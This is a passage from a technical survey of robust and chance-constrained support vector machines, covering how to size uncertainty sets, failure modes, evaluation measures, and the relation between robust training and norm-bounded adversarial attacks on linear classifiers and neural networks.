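Suppose a thermometer is accurate to within 0.2 degrees and its display rounds to the nearest degree, which can add another 0.5 degrees of error. The box then has a half-width of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 degrees. If both limits are correct, the classifier correctly labels any training record whose slack is below 1, whatever its true temperature was.

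The half-width has to be in the same units as the training data. Many users standardize each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so the half-width must be divided by that standard deviation too. If the temperatures have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, a half-width of 0.7 degrees becomes 0.07. A pressure reading that is accurate to 0.2 units and has a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a half-width of 0.4. Using the same radius for both standardized features would assume that errors are proportional to the spread of the data, which is false here. *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* (Kurtz, 2022) nevertheless uses one radius for all standardized features, because Faccini and colleagues had found that uncertainty sets aligned with the features' standard deviations performed best. That finding is a reason to expect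 good accuracy, but the radius still does not describe the measurement error.

A user who starts from a tolerance η can compute γ from the formulas for chance constraints. The resulting probability bound depends on the assumed mean and covariance. To check the bound for imputed values, the user can take complete records that were not used to estimate the moments, hide and impute some of their values, and count how often the true signed score is more than γ standard deviations below the imputed one. With η = 0.05 and 200 such records, we expect at most about 10 cases. If there are 20 or more, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, the assumed covariance is probably too small.

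The third option is to train with several values of γ and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy on held-out data. This supports a claim about accuracy on new records of the same kind, provided the user measures the final accuracy on separate data not used for training or for choosing γ. But γ then no longer corresponds to a probability that the user chose. For example, a best value of 0.6 corresponds to a tolerance of 74% under the distribution-free formula and 27% under the normal formula.

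Tuning γ can also hide a mistake in the covariance. Shivaswamy and colleagues note that γ could be absorbed into Σ, since the constraint contains only the product γ√(wᵀΣw). If the true standard deviations are twice those in Σ, a tuned value of γ = 2 is equivalent to a multiplier of 1 on the true standard deviations. The distribution-free bound on the violation rate is then 50%, not the 20% calculated from γ = 2.

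Held-out data can also favour the wrong size if future inputs are noisier than the held-out ones. Kurtz argues that the right radius is not well defined when nobody knows how large future perturbations will be, because a larger radius can improve accuracy on strongly perturbed inputs but reduce it on clean ones.

### When the set is too large

A large set may seem like the safe choice, but a set that is too large destroys the classifier. Take one feature, with a record of class +1 at 1 and a record of class −1 at −1, and let each true value lie within r of its record. By symmetry b = 0, and both robust constraints become

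w(1 − r) ≥ 1 − ξ.

Without slack, the smallest weight that satisfies this is w = 1/(1 − r). It grows without limit as r approaches 1. At r = 1 the two intervals meet and there is no solution.

With slack, training minimizes ½w² + 2C(1 − w(1 − r)) while the slack is positive. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = 2C(1 − r), so the solution is the smaller of 1/(1 − r) and 2C(1 − r). The table shows both versions for C = 1.

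| r | Weight without slack | Weight with slack allowed | Slack of each record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| 1 | No solution | 0 | 1 |

As r increases, the soft-margin weight first rises and then falls to zero. The boundary stays at x = 0 for every r below 1, so the approaching failure can't be detected from accuracy. At r = 1 the score is the constant b and there is no boundary. Any b between −1 and 1 gives the same objective value, and the classifier assigns every input to the same class. The decline starts later when C is larger, at r = 0.93 for C = 100 compared with r = 0.29 for C = 1, but the weight still reaches zero at r = 1.

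The classifier can also collapse to w = 0 in larger data sets. Suppose each class has m records and every record has a Euclidean ball of radius r. When w is close to zero, every record has positive slack. A small w then lowers the total slack by mw·(x̄₊ − x̄₋), where x̄₊ and x̄₋ are the class means, while the safety allowance raises it by 2mr‖w‖. The reduction can exceed the increase only if the means are more than 2r apart, so the classifier collapses when r reaches half the distance between them, whatever the value of C. For boxes, the limit is half the largest difference between the means in any single feature. For ellipsoids with a common covariance matrix, the limit on γ is half the Mahalanobis distance between the means.

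If the classes differ in size, the collapse can happen sooner, and the classifier then predicts the larger class for every input. This may be why Maggioni and Spinelli's robust classifier labelled every malignant tumour benign.

### The radius of robust feasibility

As the uncertainty grows, a classifier that allows no slack fails sooner than one that allows it. *Calculating Radius of Robust Feasibility of Uncertain Linear Conic Programs* (Goberna, Jeyakumar and Li, 2020) studies the size of uncertainty at which a robust problem stops having a solution. This size, called the radius of robust feasibility, is the supremum of the values of r for which some solution satisfies every constraint when all the uncertainty sets have radius r.

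For an SVM with Euclidean balls, this limit is the radius at which El Ghaoui's spheres stop growing. It equals half the margin width of the ordinary hard-margin SVM, or 1/‖w‖.

With several records per class, the hard-margin limit is usually smaller than the radius at which the soft-margin weight falls to zero. If class +1 has records at 1 and 3 and class −1 has records at −1 and −3, the hard-margin problem has no solution once r reaches 1, but the soft-margin weight reaches zero only at r = 2. Between those values the robust SVM still produces a boundary, but at least one record must have slack. If the classes already overlap at r = 0, the hard-margin problem has no solution at any radius, and only the distance between the means is useful.

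Goberna and colleagues address a much broader class of problems, so their result for SVMs gives only a safe lower bound on the limit. The bound is the optimal value of an SOCP divided by √n + 1, where n is the number of features. (The stated result has √(n + 1), but the proof gives √n + 1.) For the records at 1 and −1, the bound is 0.22, although the true limit is 1. The bound is loose partly because their theory lets every coefficient in a constraint vary, including the required margin of 1, whereas only the inputs of an SVM are uncertain. For equal Euclidean balls, training one ordinary SVM is simpler and gives the exact limit.

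Their admissible set, which contains every combination of radii that leaves the problem solvable, is more useful than a single common radius when some records are less accurate than others. For the records at 1 and −1, the radii only have to add up to less than 2. One record can therefore have a radius of 1.5 if the other's is 0.3, whereas a common radius would have to be less than 1.

Another way to avoid excessive caution is to limit the error in the data set as a whole, because a separate uncertainty set for each record allows every record to take its worst value at once. Nejati's *Adjustable Robust Optimization Reformulations for Support Vector Machines* proposes a global uncertainty set for the features, intended to better reflect how data vary in practice. A user would then have to choose the size of that set, which requires knowing how errors in different records are related.

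### Counting errors on uncertain test records

A test record with missing values has an ellipsoid of possible positions, and there is more than one way to decide whether the classifier got it right. Shivaswamy and colleagues use three measures:

- **Actual error** is the usual error rate. The missing values are filled in, the classifier makes a prediction, and the prediction is compared with the true label.
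- **Expected error** is the fraction of the ellipsoid's volume on the wrong side of the boundary.
- **Worst-case error** is 1 if any part of the ellipsoid is on the wrong side and 0 otherwise.

The worst-case error depends on the score at the centre, multiplied by the label and divided by the score's standard deviation, √(wᵀΣw). The error is 1 if this value is below γ and 0 otherwise. For the earlier sample of class +1, with a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.55, the value is 1.93. With γ = 1, the whole ellipsoid is on the correct side of the boundary, so the expected and worst-case errors are both zero. With γ = 3, the boundary cuts off 12% of the ellipsoid, so the expected error is 0.12 and the worst-case error is 1. The actual error is zero in both cases.

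The expected error of 12% is calculated by treating every point of the ellipsoid as equally likely, so it is not the probability of a mistake. If the errors are normal, the probability that this sample is on the wrong side is 2.7%, whatever γ is.

Expected error also adds little to actual error when many features are missing. If n features are uncertain and points are spread evenly through the ellipsoid, the standard deviation of the score is γ/√(n + 2) times its assumed value. With 30 missing features and γ = 1.4, it is only a quarter of the assumed value. Most of the volume is on the same side of the boundary as the centre, unless the centre is very close to it.

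Worst-case error favours the robust classifier by design, because robust training is designed to keep the ellipsoids on the correct side and worst-case error counts those that are not. An ordinary SVM doesn't depend on γ, but its worst-case error can only stay the same or rise as γ increases and the ellipsoids grow. If the gap between the two methods widens at larger values of γ, the choice of measure is therefore part of the reason. Actual error is the fairer comparison because neither method optimizes it directly and it doesn't depend on the size of the test ellipsoids.

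### Experiments with missing values

Shivaswamy and colleagues first tested their method on handwritten 3s and 8s, which differ only in a few strokes. They deleted 75% of the pixels from half of the training images and filled in the missing values by linear regression. The baseline was an ordinary SVM trained on the completed images. They also deleted 75% of the pixels from every test image, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. The robust classifier had lower error than the baseline on all three measures, with γ ranging from 0 to 5.

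The other experiments used the Heart, Ionosphere and Sonar data, with 90% of the records for training and 10% for testing. Shivaswamy and colleagues deleted half the feature values from 50% of the training records in a low-noise version and from 90% in a high-noise version. In both versions, they deleted half the values from every test record. They averaged the error over ten random repetitions and plotted it against γ, from 0 to 1.4. For comparison, they trained and tested an ordinary SVM on the complete data.

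With a suitable γ, the robust classifier's actual error was very close to that of the SVM with complete data, which is a stronger result than an improvement in worst-case error. A plausible explanation is that the robust constraint discourages large weights on features that are hard to predict from the others. The test records had missing values too, so large weights on those features would also have caused errors at test time.

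However, the test curves were the only way to identify the "suitable" γ. Someone using the method would have to choose γ without the test labels, and would probably get a somewhat higher error than the curve's minimum. The test sets were also small. Each Sonar test set had about 21 records, so one record changed the error in a single run by almost five percentage points.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the probability guarantee. At γ = 1.4, the largest value used for these three data sets, the distribution-free tolerance is 34%, and reaching 20% would have required γ = 2. The curves therefore mainly show how γ works as a tuning parameter. Only the digit experiment used a stricter tolerance, 3.8% at γ = 5.

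In regression, the choice of measure matters even more. Shivaswamy and colleagues propose two robust versions of a linear predictor. The "close to mean" version limits how far an uncertain input can move the prediction. It requires the prediction to change by θ or more with probability at most η, and the two-sided Chebyshev inequality ensures this if

√(wᵀΣw) ≤ θ√η.

The "small residual" version limits the prediction error itself. If the prediction at the mean input is off by e, it requires

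√(wᵀΣw + e²) ≤ (ξ + ε)√η,

where ε is the error that training allows without a penalty and ξ is the slack. For a predictor with √(wᵀΣw) = 0.3 and e = 0.4, the left side is 0.5. With η = 0.25, the allowed error ξ + ε must be at least 1.

Shivaswamy and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary support vector regression on simulated data and on Boston house prices. They report better results, but they measured the movement of the prediction, the expected residual √(wᵀΣw + e²) and the worst-case residual, all of which include the quantity that robust training limits. The comparison therefore does not show that the robust predictors were closer to the true values on the test data.

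### Results across more data sets

Larger benchmarks reduce the risk that a result depends on one favourable data set. Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification*, derived robust versions of SVMs, logistic regression and decision trees for errors in the features and in the labels. They report that the robust versions performed better across many data sets and that all could be solved in practical time. As with the smaller comparisons, the better performance supports modelling the errors only if the ordinary classifier had a well-tuned penalty on w.

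Bertsimas, Dunn and Paskov (2022), in *Stable Classification*, used robust optimization for a different purpose, to make classifiers more stable. A classifier is unstable if a small change in the training data greatly changes the model and its predictions. On 30 data sets, their robust versions of four methods, including SVMs, were more stable and in some cases more accurate. Stability can matter even when accuracy doesn't improve, for example in a hospital that retrains its classifier every month and doesn't want the same patient to get a different prediction each time. A user choosing r can measure stability by retraining on slightly altered data and counting the predictions that change.

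Kurtz trained robust SVMs with six radii from 0.001 to 0.5 and tested them on clean records and on records moved a given distance in the direction most likely to cause an error. The comparison also included an ordinary ensemble, in which 15 SVMs trained on random samples of the data vote on each prediction, and a new robust ensemble. Training the robust ensemble starts with one robust SVM. Each later step moves the training records within their balls to make the hyperplanes found so far misclassify them, then trains an ordinary SVM on the moved records, until there are 15 hyperplanes. Records that more of the earlier hyperplanes misclassify get more weight.

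The table gives the accuracy for telling the digit 3 from all other digits, with Euclidean balls. The robust ensemble in the last two columns uses a fast approximate rule for moving the records.

| Test perturbation | Ordinary ensemble | Robust SVM, r = 0.001 | Robust SVM, r = 0.1 | Robust SVM, r = 0.5 | Robust ensemble, r = 0.001 | Robust ensemble, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 98.1% | 97.5% | 97.2% |
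| 0.5 | 91.4% | 79.7% | 88.3% | 96.7% | 96.4% | 93.9% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 41.7% | 62.8% | 87.2% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 9.4% | 23.3% | 51.7% | 45.0% | 59.4% |

On clean data, the robust SVM with r = 0.1 classifies three more of the 360 test images correctly than the one with r = 0.5, so choosing by clean accuracy would favor r = 0.1. With a perturbation of 1, however, its accuracy is 62.8%, compared with 87.2% for r = 0.5. The larger radius loses little accuracy on clean data here, and on the Wisconsin breast cancer data the robust SVM with r = 0.5 matched the ordinary ensemble's 95.0%.

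The robust ensemble depends much less on the radius, which Kurtz presents as its main advantage. But the robust SVM in this comparison has no ½‖w‖² term, because Kurtz relies on the robust constraints to penalize w, and with r = 0.001 they add almost no penalty. If the training data are separable, every separating hyperplane more than 0.001 from all the records has zero loss once w is long enough, so training does not favor a wide margin. This probably explains why the robust SVM with a tiny radius did worse than the ordinary ensemble. All but one of the robust ensemble's hyperplanes come from SVMs that include the ½‖w‖² term, which may account for much of its stability. A robust SVM with this term would have been a better baseline.

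The ensemble also has a new parameter, the number of hyperplanes. On the breast cancer data, with r = 0.1 and a perturbation of 1, the version that calculates the movements exactly was 90.0% accurate with 5 hyperplanes but 82.1% accurate with 75. This version is also slow to train, taking 1,109 seconds on the digit task with r = 0.5, compared with 24 seconds for the approximate version and 21 for the robust SVM.

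Kurtz suggests choosing the radius with the best average accuracy over all perturbation sizes. On the digit task, this rule would favor a classifier that always predicts "not a 3", which is right about 90% of the time whatever the perturbation. The best average in the experiment is 86.0%, from the approximate ensemble with r = 0.5. The rule works better if the average covers only plausible perturbations and gives both classes equal weight, which lowers the constant classifier's score to 50%.

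Kurtz also concludes that Euclidean balls perform much better than boxes, but the comparison is uneven because each classifier was tested on perturbations in the same norm as the uncertainty sets used to train it. In the simulated data with five features, a box perturbation of size 1 can move a record a Euclidean distance of up to 2.24, so the test was harder for the box classifiers. Small differences on these data are also unreliable because one record in the 40-record test set changes accuracy by 2.5%. Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 2.5%. Averages over the five random splits would usually fall between these multiples, so the figures are probably medians or come from a single split.

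### Signs of a badly chosen size

Most of these failures leave a visible trace, although it is often not in the test accuracy.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The sets are too large | ‖w‖ is close to zero, almost every slack is close to 1, and eventually every input gets the same class |
| The hard-margin problem has no solution | The solver reports infeasibility, and r is at least half the ordinary SVM's margin |
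| The covariance is too small | Hidden values violate their constraints more often than η |
| The radius is in the wrong units | Changing a feature from metres to centimetres, without converting its error, changes the predictions |
| The search range is too narrow | The best r or γ is the largest value tried |
| The user tuned γ on the test data | The error rises on a new test set |
| The sets act only as a penalty on w | An ordinary SVM with a tuned C, and a tuned ‖w‖₁ penalty if the sets are boxes, does equally well |
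| The measure favours the robust method | Worst-case error improves but actual error does not |

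## How the assumed perturbations compare with norm-bounded attacks

A norm-bounded adversarial perturbation is a change to a test input, of size at most r in a given norm, that an attacker chooses to cause an error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described a fast way to compute such changes, and researchers have studied them mostly in neural networks. The attacker chooses from the same balls and boxes that robust SVMs use, but the methods differ in which data are perturbed and in the source of the perturbation. The table includes a variant by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, in which all the training records share one error budget.

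| Method | What moves | Who or what chooses the move | Allowed moves | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust SVM, as in *Robust classification and regression using support vector machines* | The true value behind a training record | The worst case, separately for each record | A ball, box or ellipsoid | Correct on the whole set if the slack is below 1 |
| Chance-constrained SVM of Bhattacharyya and colleagues | The same | A normal distribution | A given mean and covariance | Correct with probability at least 1 − η if the slack is below 1 |
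| Chance-constrained SVM of Shivaswamy and colleagues | The same | The worst distribution | Any with a given mean and covariance | The same |
| Interval SVM of Bhadra and colleagues | The same | The worst distribution | Independent errors with known means and ranges | The same |
| Total support vector classification of Bi and Zhang | The same | The training procedure, in the classifier's favour | A ball | None for the worst case |
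| Shared budget of Xu and colleagues | All training records together | The worst case | Moves whose lengths add up to at most c | A limit on the total slack |
| MPM of Lanckriet and colleagues | The distribution of a class | The worst distribution | Any with a given mean and covariance | Accuracy of at least α on new inputs of each class |
| Norm-bounded attack | One test input | An attacker who knows the classifier | A ball or box of radius r | Correct if the signed score exceeds r times the dual norm of w |

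### Who the opponent is

Only the last row requires an opponent who wants the classifier to fail. Shivaswamy and colleagues refer to a "worst distribution", but the errors they discuss come from missing or censored data and harmless variation in handwriting. In 2001, Lanckriet and colleagues used the worst case to avoid assuming a particular density for each class, and they mentioned no adversary. Bi and Zhang were concerned with sampling, modelling and instrument errors. Even in 2017, Couellan and Jan attributed the uncertainty to living cells moving under a microscope and to details too small for it to resolve.

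Xu and colleagues do include an opponent in their 2008 paper, where they describe spam senders changing their messages to get past a filter. They credit Globerson and Roweis with considering this kind of manipulation in 2006. Kurtz gives fraud detection as another example.

The difference matters because an attacker can respond to the classifier. If a laboratory retrains its classifier, its thermometer's errors stay the same, but a spammer who notices that a filter has changed will look for a new weakness.

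### The same loss for a linear classifier

Despite the different motives, the robust SVM with the same radius r for all records has exactly the loss that an attacker could cause on its training records. Write s = y(w·x + b) for the signed score of an input and ‖w‖∗ for the dual norm of w. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), is the slack that an ordinary SVM assigns to the input. It never rises when s rises, so the attacker does the most damage by making s as low as possible. By the dual-norm formula, the lowest value within the ball is s − r‖w‖∗. It follows that

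max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of max(0, 1 − y(w·(x + δ) + b)) = max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + r‖w‖∗).

The right side is the slack in the robust SVM. Each change δ affects only the loss of its own record, so the largest total loss is the sum of the largest losses on each record. Multiplying this sum by C and adding ½‖w‖² gives the robust SVM's training problem. Training a linear SVM against the worst attack on every record is therefore the same as solving the robust counterpart.

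The argument holds for any loss that never increases with the signed score, so it also applies to the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−s)), and to a count of errors.

For a box, the worst change is δ = −y·r·sign(w), which moves every feature by r in the direction that lowers the signed score. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every feature by r in the direction that raises the loss, which is the same change for logistic regression. With the hinge loss, the gradient is zero where the signed score is above 1, so the method changes nothing there, but the formula with sign(w) still gives the worst change.

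Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original images. When they changed every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, it misclassified 99%.

They also derived the training loss for logistic regression under attack, with r‖w‖₁ inside the loss. However, their printed formula multiplies r‖w‖₁ by y, which is correct only for class +1. For class −1 it gives the loss under the most favourable change, as in Bi and Zhang's method. The correct loss for both classes is

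log(1 + exp(r‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

For example, for the earlier classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −10, a box with r = 0.5 gives r‖w‖₁ = 3.5. An input of class −1 with a score of −3 has a loss of 0.05 without an attack and 0.97 under the worst attack. The printed formula gives 0.0015 for the attacked loss, so a program that used it would calculate that attacks on class −1 reduce the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a norm inside the loss behaves differently from an ordinary ‖w‖₁ penalty. If an input has a signed score of 10, the same attack lowers it to 6.5, and the hinge loss remains zero. The loss on that input then does not favour smaller weights, whereas an ordinary penalty always does. This is consistent with the earlier result that equal boxes amount to a limit on ‖w‖₁, because the limit for a given radius depends on the data. When the classes are hard to separate, most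 records have positive loss, so the norm inside the loss still favours smaller weights. Goodfellow and colleagues note that adversarial training then makes underfitting worse.

### The smallest successful attack

The smallest change that moves a correctly classified input to the boundary has size equal to the input's signed score divided by the dual norm of w. For the sample at (3, 1), whose score is 3, the sizes are as follows.

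| Norm of the attack | Smallest size | Change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 3/5 = 0.60 | (−0.36, −0.48) |
| ℓ∞ | 3/7 = 0.43 | (−0.43, −0.43) |
| ℓ1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | (0, −0.75) |

The ℓ∞ figure is the smallest only because that norm measures the largest change to any single feature. The ℓ∞ change has a Euclidean length of 0.61, slightly longer than the ℓ2 change.

A record's slack in the robust SVM is below 1 exactly when this distance is greater than r. This is why only the box, of the three balls with r = 0.5, gave the sample a slack above 1.

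The same division gives the accuracy of a linear classifier under attack, without simulating any attacks. Suppose the classifier gets 97 of 100 test records right, and 12 of those 97 lie within 0.5 of the decision boundary. Its accuracy under the worst attacks of size 0.5 is 85%. Sorting the distances gives the accuracy for every other attack size.

### Training records and test inputs

The two losses are equal on the training records, but an attacker changes inputs that arrive after training. We can compute each new input's distance from the boundary when it arrives, but robust training does not guarantee how many will be far enough away.

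Xu and colleagues treat each test record as a moved copy of a training record of the same class. Suppose record i moves by δᵢ, and the lengths of all the moves add up to at most c. A move of δᵢ changes the hinge loss by at most ‖δᵢ‖‖w‖∗, so the total test loss is at most the total training loss plus c‖w‖∗. For example, if 100 records move by an average of 0.05, then c = 100 × 0.05 = 5. With a total training loss of 5 and a dual norm of 2, the total test loss is at most 5 + 5 × 2 = 15. Every misclassified record has a loss of at least 1, so the classifier gets at most 15 test records wrong.

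This bound does not require the records to be independent draws from one distribution. But c has to cover the distances between real test and training records, which are usually large when there are many features. The bound can then exceed the number of test records.

Xu and colleagues prove that, when the classes overlap, training against the worst perturbations within a shared budget c is equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty of c‖w‖∗. They prefer a shared budget because they consider separate sets for each record overly conservative. This objection is reasonable for measurement errors but much weaker for attacks on test inputs, because a spammer can alter every message separately. With 100 records, a dual norm of 5 and a radius of r = 0.5 for each record, separate attacks can add up to 250 to the total loss, while a shared budget of 0.5 can add at most 2.5.

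### Attacks on the observed features

The ellipsoid of a record with missing values has no width along the observed features, and complete records have no ellipsoid. The training problem of Shivaswamy and colleagues therefore does not account for an attacker who alters an observed value.

It can even make such attacks easier. For example, the training data could consist of the earlier class +1 record, with a measured value of 2 and an imputed value of 1.2, and a complete class −1 record at (0, 0). An ordinary SVM trained on these values has w = (0.74, 0.44), so an attacker who can change only the first feature has to move it by 1.36 to reach the boundary from either record.

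With normal errors and a tolerance of 5%, the imputed value is too uncertain to help, as in the earlier calculation. The solution is w = (1, 0), so a change of 1 in the first feature is enough for an attack to succeed. The smallest successful Euclidean attack shrinks from 1.17 to 1. The chance constraint moves weight away from the uncertain feature, which is sensible when values are missing, but makes the classifier more dependent on the feature that the attacker can change.

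To cover both problems, a user can subtract both r‖w‖∗ and γ√(wᵀΣw) in each constraint, including those for complete records. The result is still an SOCP. If the slack of an incomplete record is below 1, the classifier labels it correctly with probability at least 1 − η, even after an attack of size r.

### Random noise and aimed changes

A chance constraint can allow for long random errors and still leave a classifier vulnerable to much shorter attacks. If each pixel in a 28 × 28 image (784 features) has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the average squared length of the whole error is 784σ², so its typical length is 28σ. But the distribution-free chance constraint with a tolerance of 5% corresponds to a ball of radius only 4.36σ.

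Such a small ball is enough because only the part of the error along w changes the score, and that part has a standard deviation of σ. Nearly all of the error's length lies in the other 783 directions, where it moves the image parallel to the boundary, whereas an attacker puts the full length along w.

| Change to the image | Euclidean length | Effect on the signed score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical noise | 28σ | A rise or fall of about σ‖w‖ |
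| Allowance for 5%, normal errors | 1.64σ | A fall of 1.64σ‖w‖ |
| Allowance for 5%, any distribution | 4.36σ | A fall of 4.36σ‖w‖ |
| Attack as long as the noise | 28σ | A fall of 28σ‖w‖ |

An attack of length 28σ is therefore 6.4 times as strong as the distribution-free allowance and 17 times as strong as the normal one. The probability that normal noise would lower the score that much is below 10⁻¹⁷⁰. A much shorter attack, slightly longer than 4.36σ, is enough to take an image across the boundary if the image only just meets the distribution-free constraint with a slack of 1. An attack of this length at right angles to the noise would increase the total length of the error only from 28σ to about 28.3σ, so it would be hard to detect from the size of the error.

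A smaller tolerance enlarges the ball. Under the distribution-free formula, γ reaches 28 when η is 1/(1 + 28²), or 0.13%, and the constraint then covers attacks as large in norm as the typical noise. The multiplier can be this large because the ambiguity set includes distributions in which a very large error along w occasionally occurs. Under normality, no realistic tolerance gives such a large multiplier.

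The comparison is similar when every pixel changes by the same amount ε. If all the weights have size m, random signs change the score by about 28εm, whereas an attacker who chooses the signs can change it by 784εm. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adding random noise during training is therefore an inefficient defence. They tested this on a neural network for handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. Without any defence, the network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked test images. Training with a random change of +ε or −ε in every pixel left the error at 86.2%, and uniform noise between −ε and ε left it at 90.4%. Training on attacked images reduced it to 17.9%. These results agree with the calculation for linear scores, although the network was not linear.

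### An attacker who moves a class

The MPM's bound applies to new inputs only if they come from a class with the stated mean and covariance, and an attacker can change both. In the earlier example with one feature, class −1 has mean −3 and standard deviation 2, the threshold is at 1, and the bound on the error is 20%. Suppose the class is normally distributed and an attacker shifts every member towards the threshold by the same amount.

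| Shift | New mean | Error if the class is normal | Worst-case bound for the new mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 2.3% | 20% |
| 2 | −1 | 16% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

The original 20% bound no longer applies after any shift, although the actual error stays below 20% until the shift reaches about 2.3. Assuming normality doesn't help, because the 2.3% figure also depends on the old mean.

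With r = 2, an attacker can also cause the same 16% error by moving only the inputs between −1 and 1, which are 13.6% of the class, to just past the threshold. This raises the class mean by only 0.17, to −2.83, and the standard deviation from 2 to 2.25. Someone who monitors the class mean could easily miss such an attack.

We can still get a valid bound from the original moments. An attack of size r succeeds only on inputs within r of the threshold or beyond it. If we move the threshold r closer to the class mean and apply the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the resulting bound holds for every attack of that size, selective or not. For r = 1, the bound for class −1 is 30.8%. Class +1 has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, so its bound is 50%. With more features, we subtract r‖w‖∗ from the mean signed score of each class.

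Training can also take the attack into account. In one dimension, this amounts to moving each mean towards the other by r before training the MPM. For r = 1, the means become 2 and −2, which gives γ = 4/3, a threshold of 0.67 and an error bound of 36% for each class. With the original threshold, the bound for the weaker class is 50%.

### Changes that alter the true class

Measurement error can't change the class of a sample. A malignant tumour stays malignant wherever its true measurements lie within the uncertainty set. An attacker, however, changes the input itself, and a large enough change can change its true class, in which case the classifier's output should change too. Kurtz explicitly states the usual assumption that a perturbed record keeps its label.

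Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on r. Goodfellow and colleagues justify small changes by the precision of the data. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard any detail smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes below that level. They justify their change of 0.25 to the digits on the grounds that the pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the altered images easily.

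*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) is about consistent attacks, which cause an error without changing the true class. According to the paper, their basic properties remain poorly understood despite an established literature on robust training.

Suppose, for example, that an input belongs to class +1 exactly when its first feature is positive, but the trained classifier has w = (1, 0.5) and b = 0. From (0.5, 0), the shortest Euclidean change to the classifier's boundary has length 0.45 and leads to (0.1, −0.2). A slightly longer change in the same direction makes the classifier predict −1, which is an error because the first feature is still positive. With the correct weights, (1, 0), the classifier's boundary would match the true one. The shortest change would then lead to (0, 0), and any successful attack would also change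 the true class.

The robust loss does not account for this difference. For r = 0.6, the ball around (0.5, 0) includes (−0.1, 0), whose true class is −1. Even the perfect classifier therefore counts as failing on this input. A high error under attack can mean that the classifier has the wrong weights or that r is too large for the problem.

True classes can also be uncertain near the boundary. The 2025 paper includes models in which the probability of class +1 changes gradually with a score. If that probability were 1/(1 + exp(−x₁)) in the example, it would be 62% at the original input and 52% at (0.1, −0.2). No sharp point would separate attacks that change the true class from those that don't.

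### Recent work on linear classifiers

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* describes the past five years of research on adversarial training in linear models as extensive. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) also reports a well-established connection with ridge regression, which penalizes ‖w‖² when predicting a number. If a prediction is off by e, an attack within a Euclidean ball can raise the squared error to

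(|e| + r‖w‖)² = e² + 2r|e|‖w‖ + r²‖w‖².

The last term is a ridge penalty with weight r². The middle term makes the penalty larger for records that the model predicts badly. For e = 0.3 and r‖w‖ = 0.5, the worst squared error is 0.64, but the sum without the middle term is only 0.34.

Many researchers now train linear classifiers by gradient descent instead of solving a cone program. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) gives an example where this is very slow. Two inputs of class +1 lie at (½, ¼) and (½, ½), the attacker can change each feature by up to ¼, and the classifier has no constant term b. An attack can reduce the second feature of the first input to zero, so only the first feature helps protect that input. The hard-margin robust SVM has w = (4, 0), while the ordinary SVM has w = (1.6, 0.8).

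Gradient descent on the logistic loss under attack approaches the robust direction for every fixed step size, but slowly. After t steps, the distance between the unit vectors in the two directions is roughly ln(ln t)/ln t, which is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. A quadratic programming solver would find the exact direction almost immediately.

However, slow convergence does little practical harm in this example, because with a distance of 0.19 the classifier still achieves about 98% of the best possible margin under attack. It would be a greater problem for someone who wants the second weight to be zero, for example to avoid measuring that feature.

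*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) describes exactly how the weights change during training with stochastic gradient descent when there are many features, whereas the robust counterpart describes only the solution.

### Why the formula is not exact for deep networks

The equality between the robust loss and the attacked loss relies on the score being linear in the input. Many deep networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into regions and the score follows one linear formula in each. For these networks, the dual-norm formula is exact if the whole ball lies in one region. Otherwise, it can overestimate or underestimate the attacked loss.

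Suppose a network with one input x has the score 1 − x − 3·max(0, x − 0.5). At x = 0, where the true class is +1, the score is 1 and its slope is −1, so the linear formula predicts a worst score of 0.3 for r = 0.7. But the slope becomes −4 at x = 0.5, so the score at x = 0.7 is −0.3, and an attack can make the network misclassify an input that is safe according to the formula.

Goodfellow and colleagues nevertheless attribute adversarial examples to networks being too linear, which lets many small input changes add up to a large change in the score. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the assumption behind this explanation by computing a network's linear pieces exactly. The path from an image to its attacked version crossed many pieces, and tended to cross more than paths in random directions did. According to the paper, this contradicts the linear explanation.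 It does show that the linear formula is not exact over such a distance. But the number of pieces does not measure how much the slope changes between them, so a linear approximation could still predict the direction of a successful attack. The success of the fast gradient sign method suggests that it often does.

Adversarial training of deep networks is a min-max problem whose inner maximum has no convenient formula. As *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* describes, researchers approximate that maximum with one or several attack steps. The paper instead lets the adversary perturb features rather than inputs, so that results for linear models apply. With a kernel, however, covering attacks on the input again requires an enclosing ball in feature space, which can allow for far too much perturbation.

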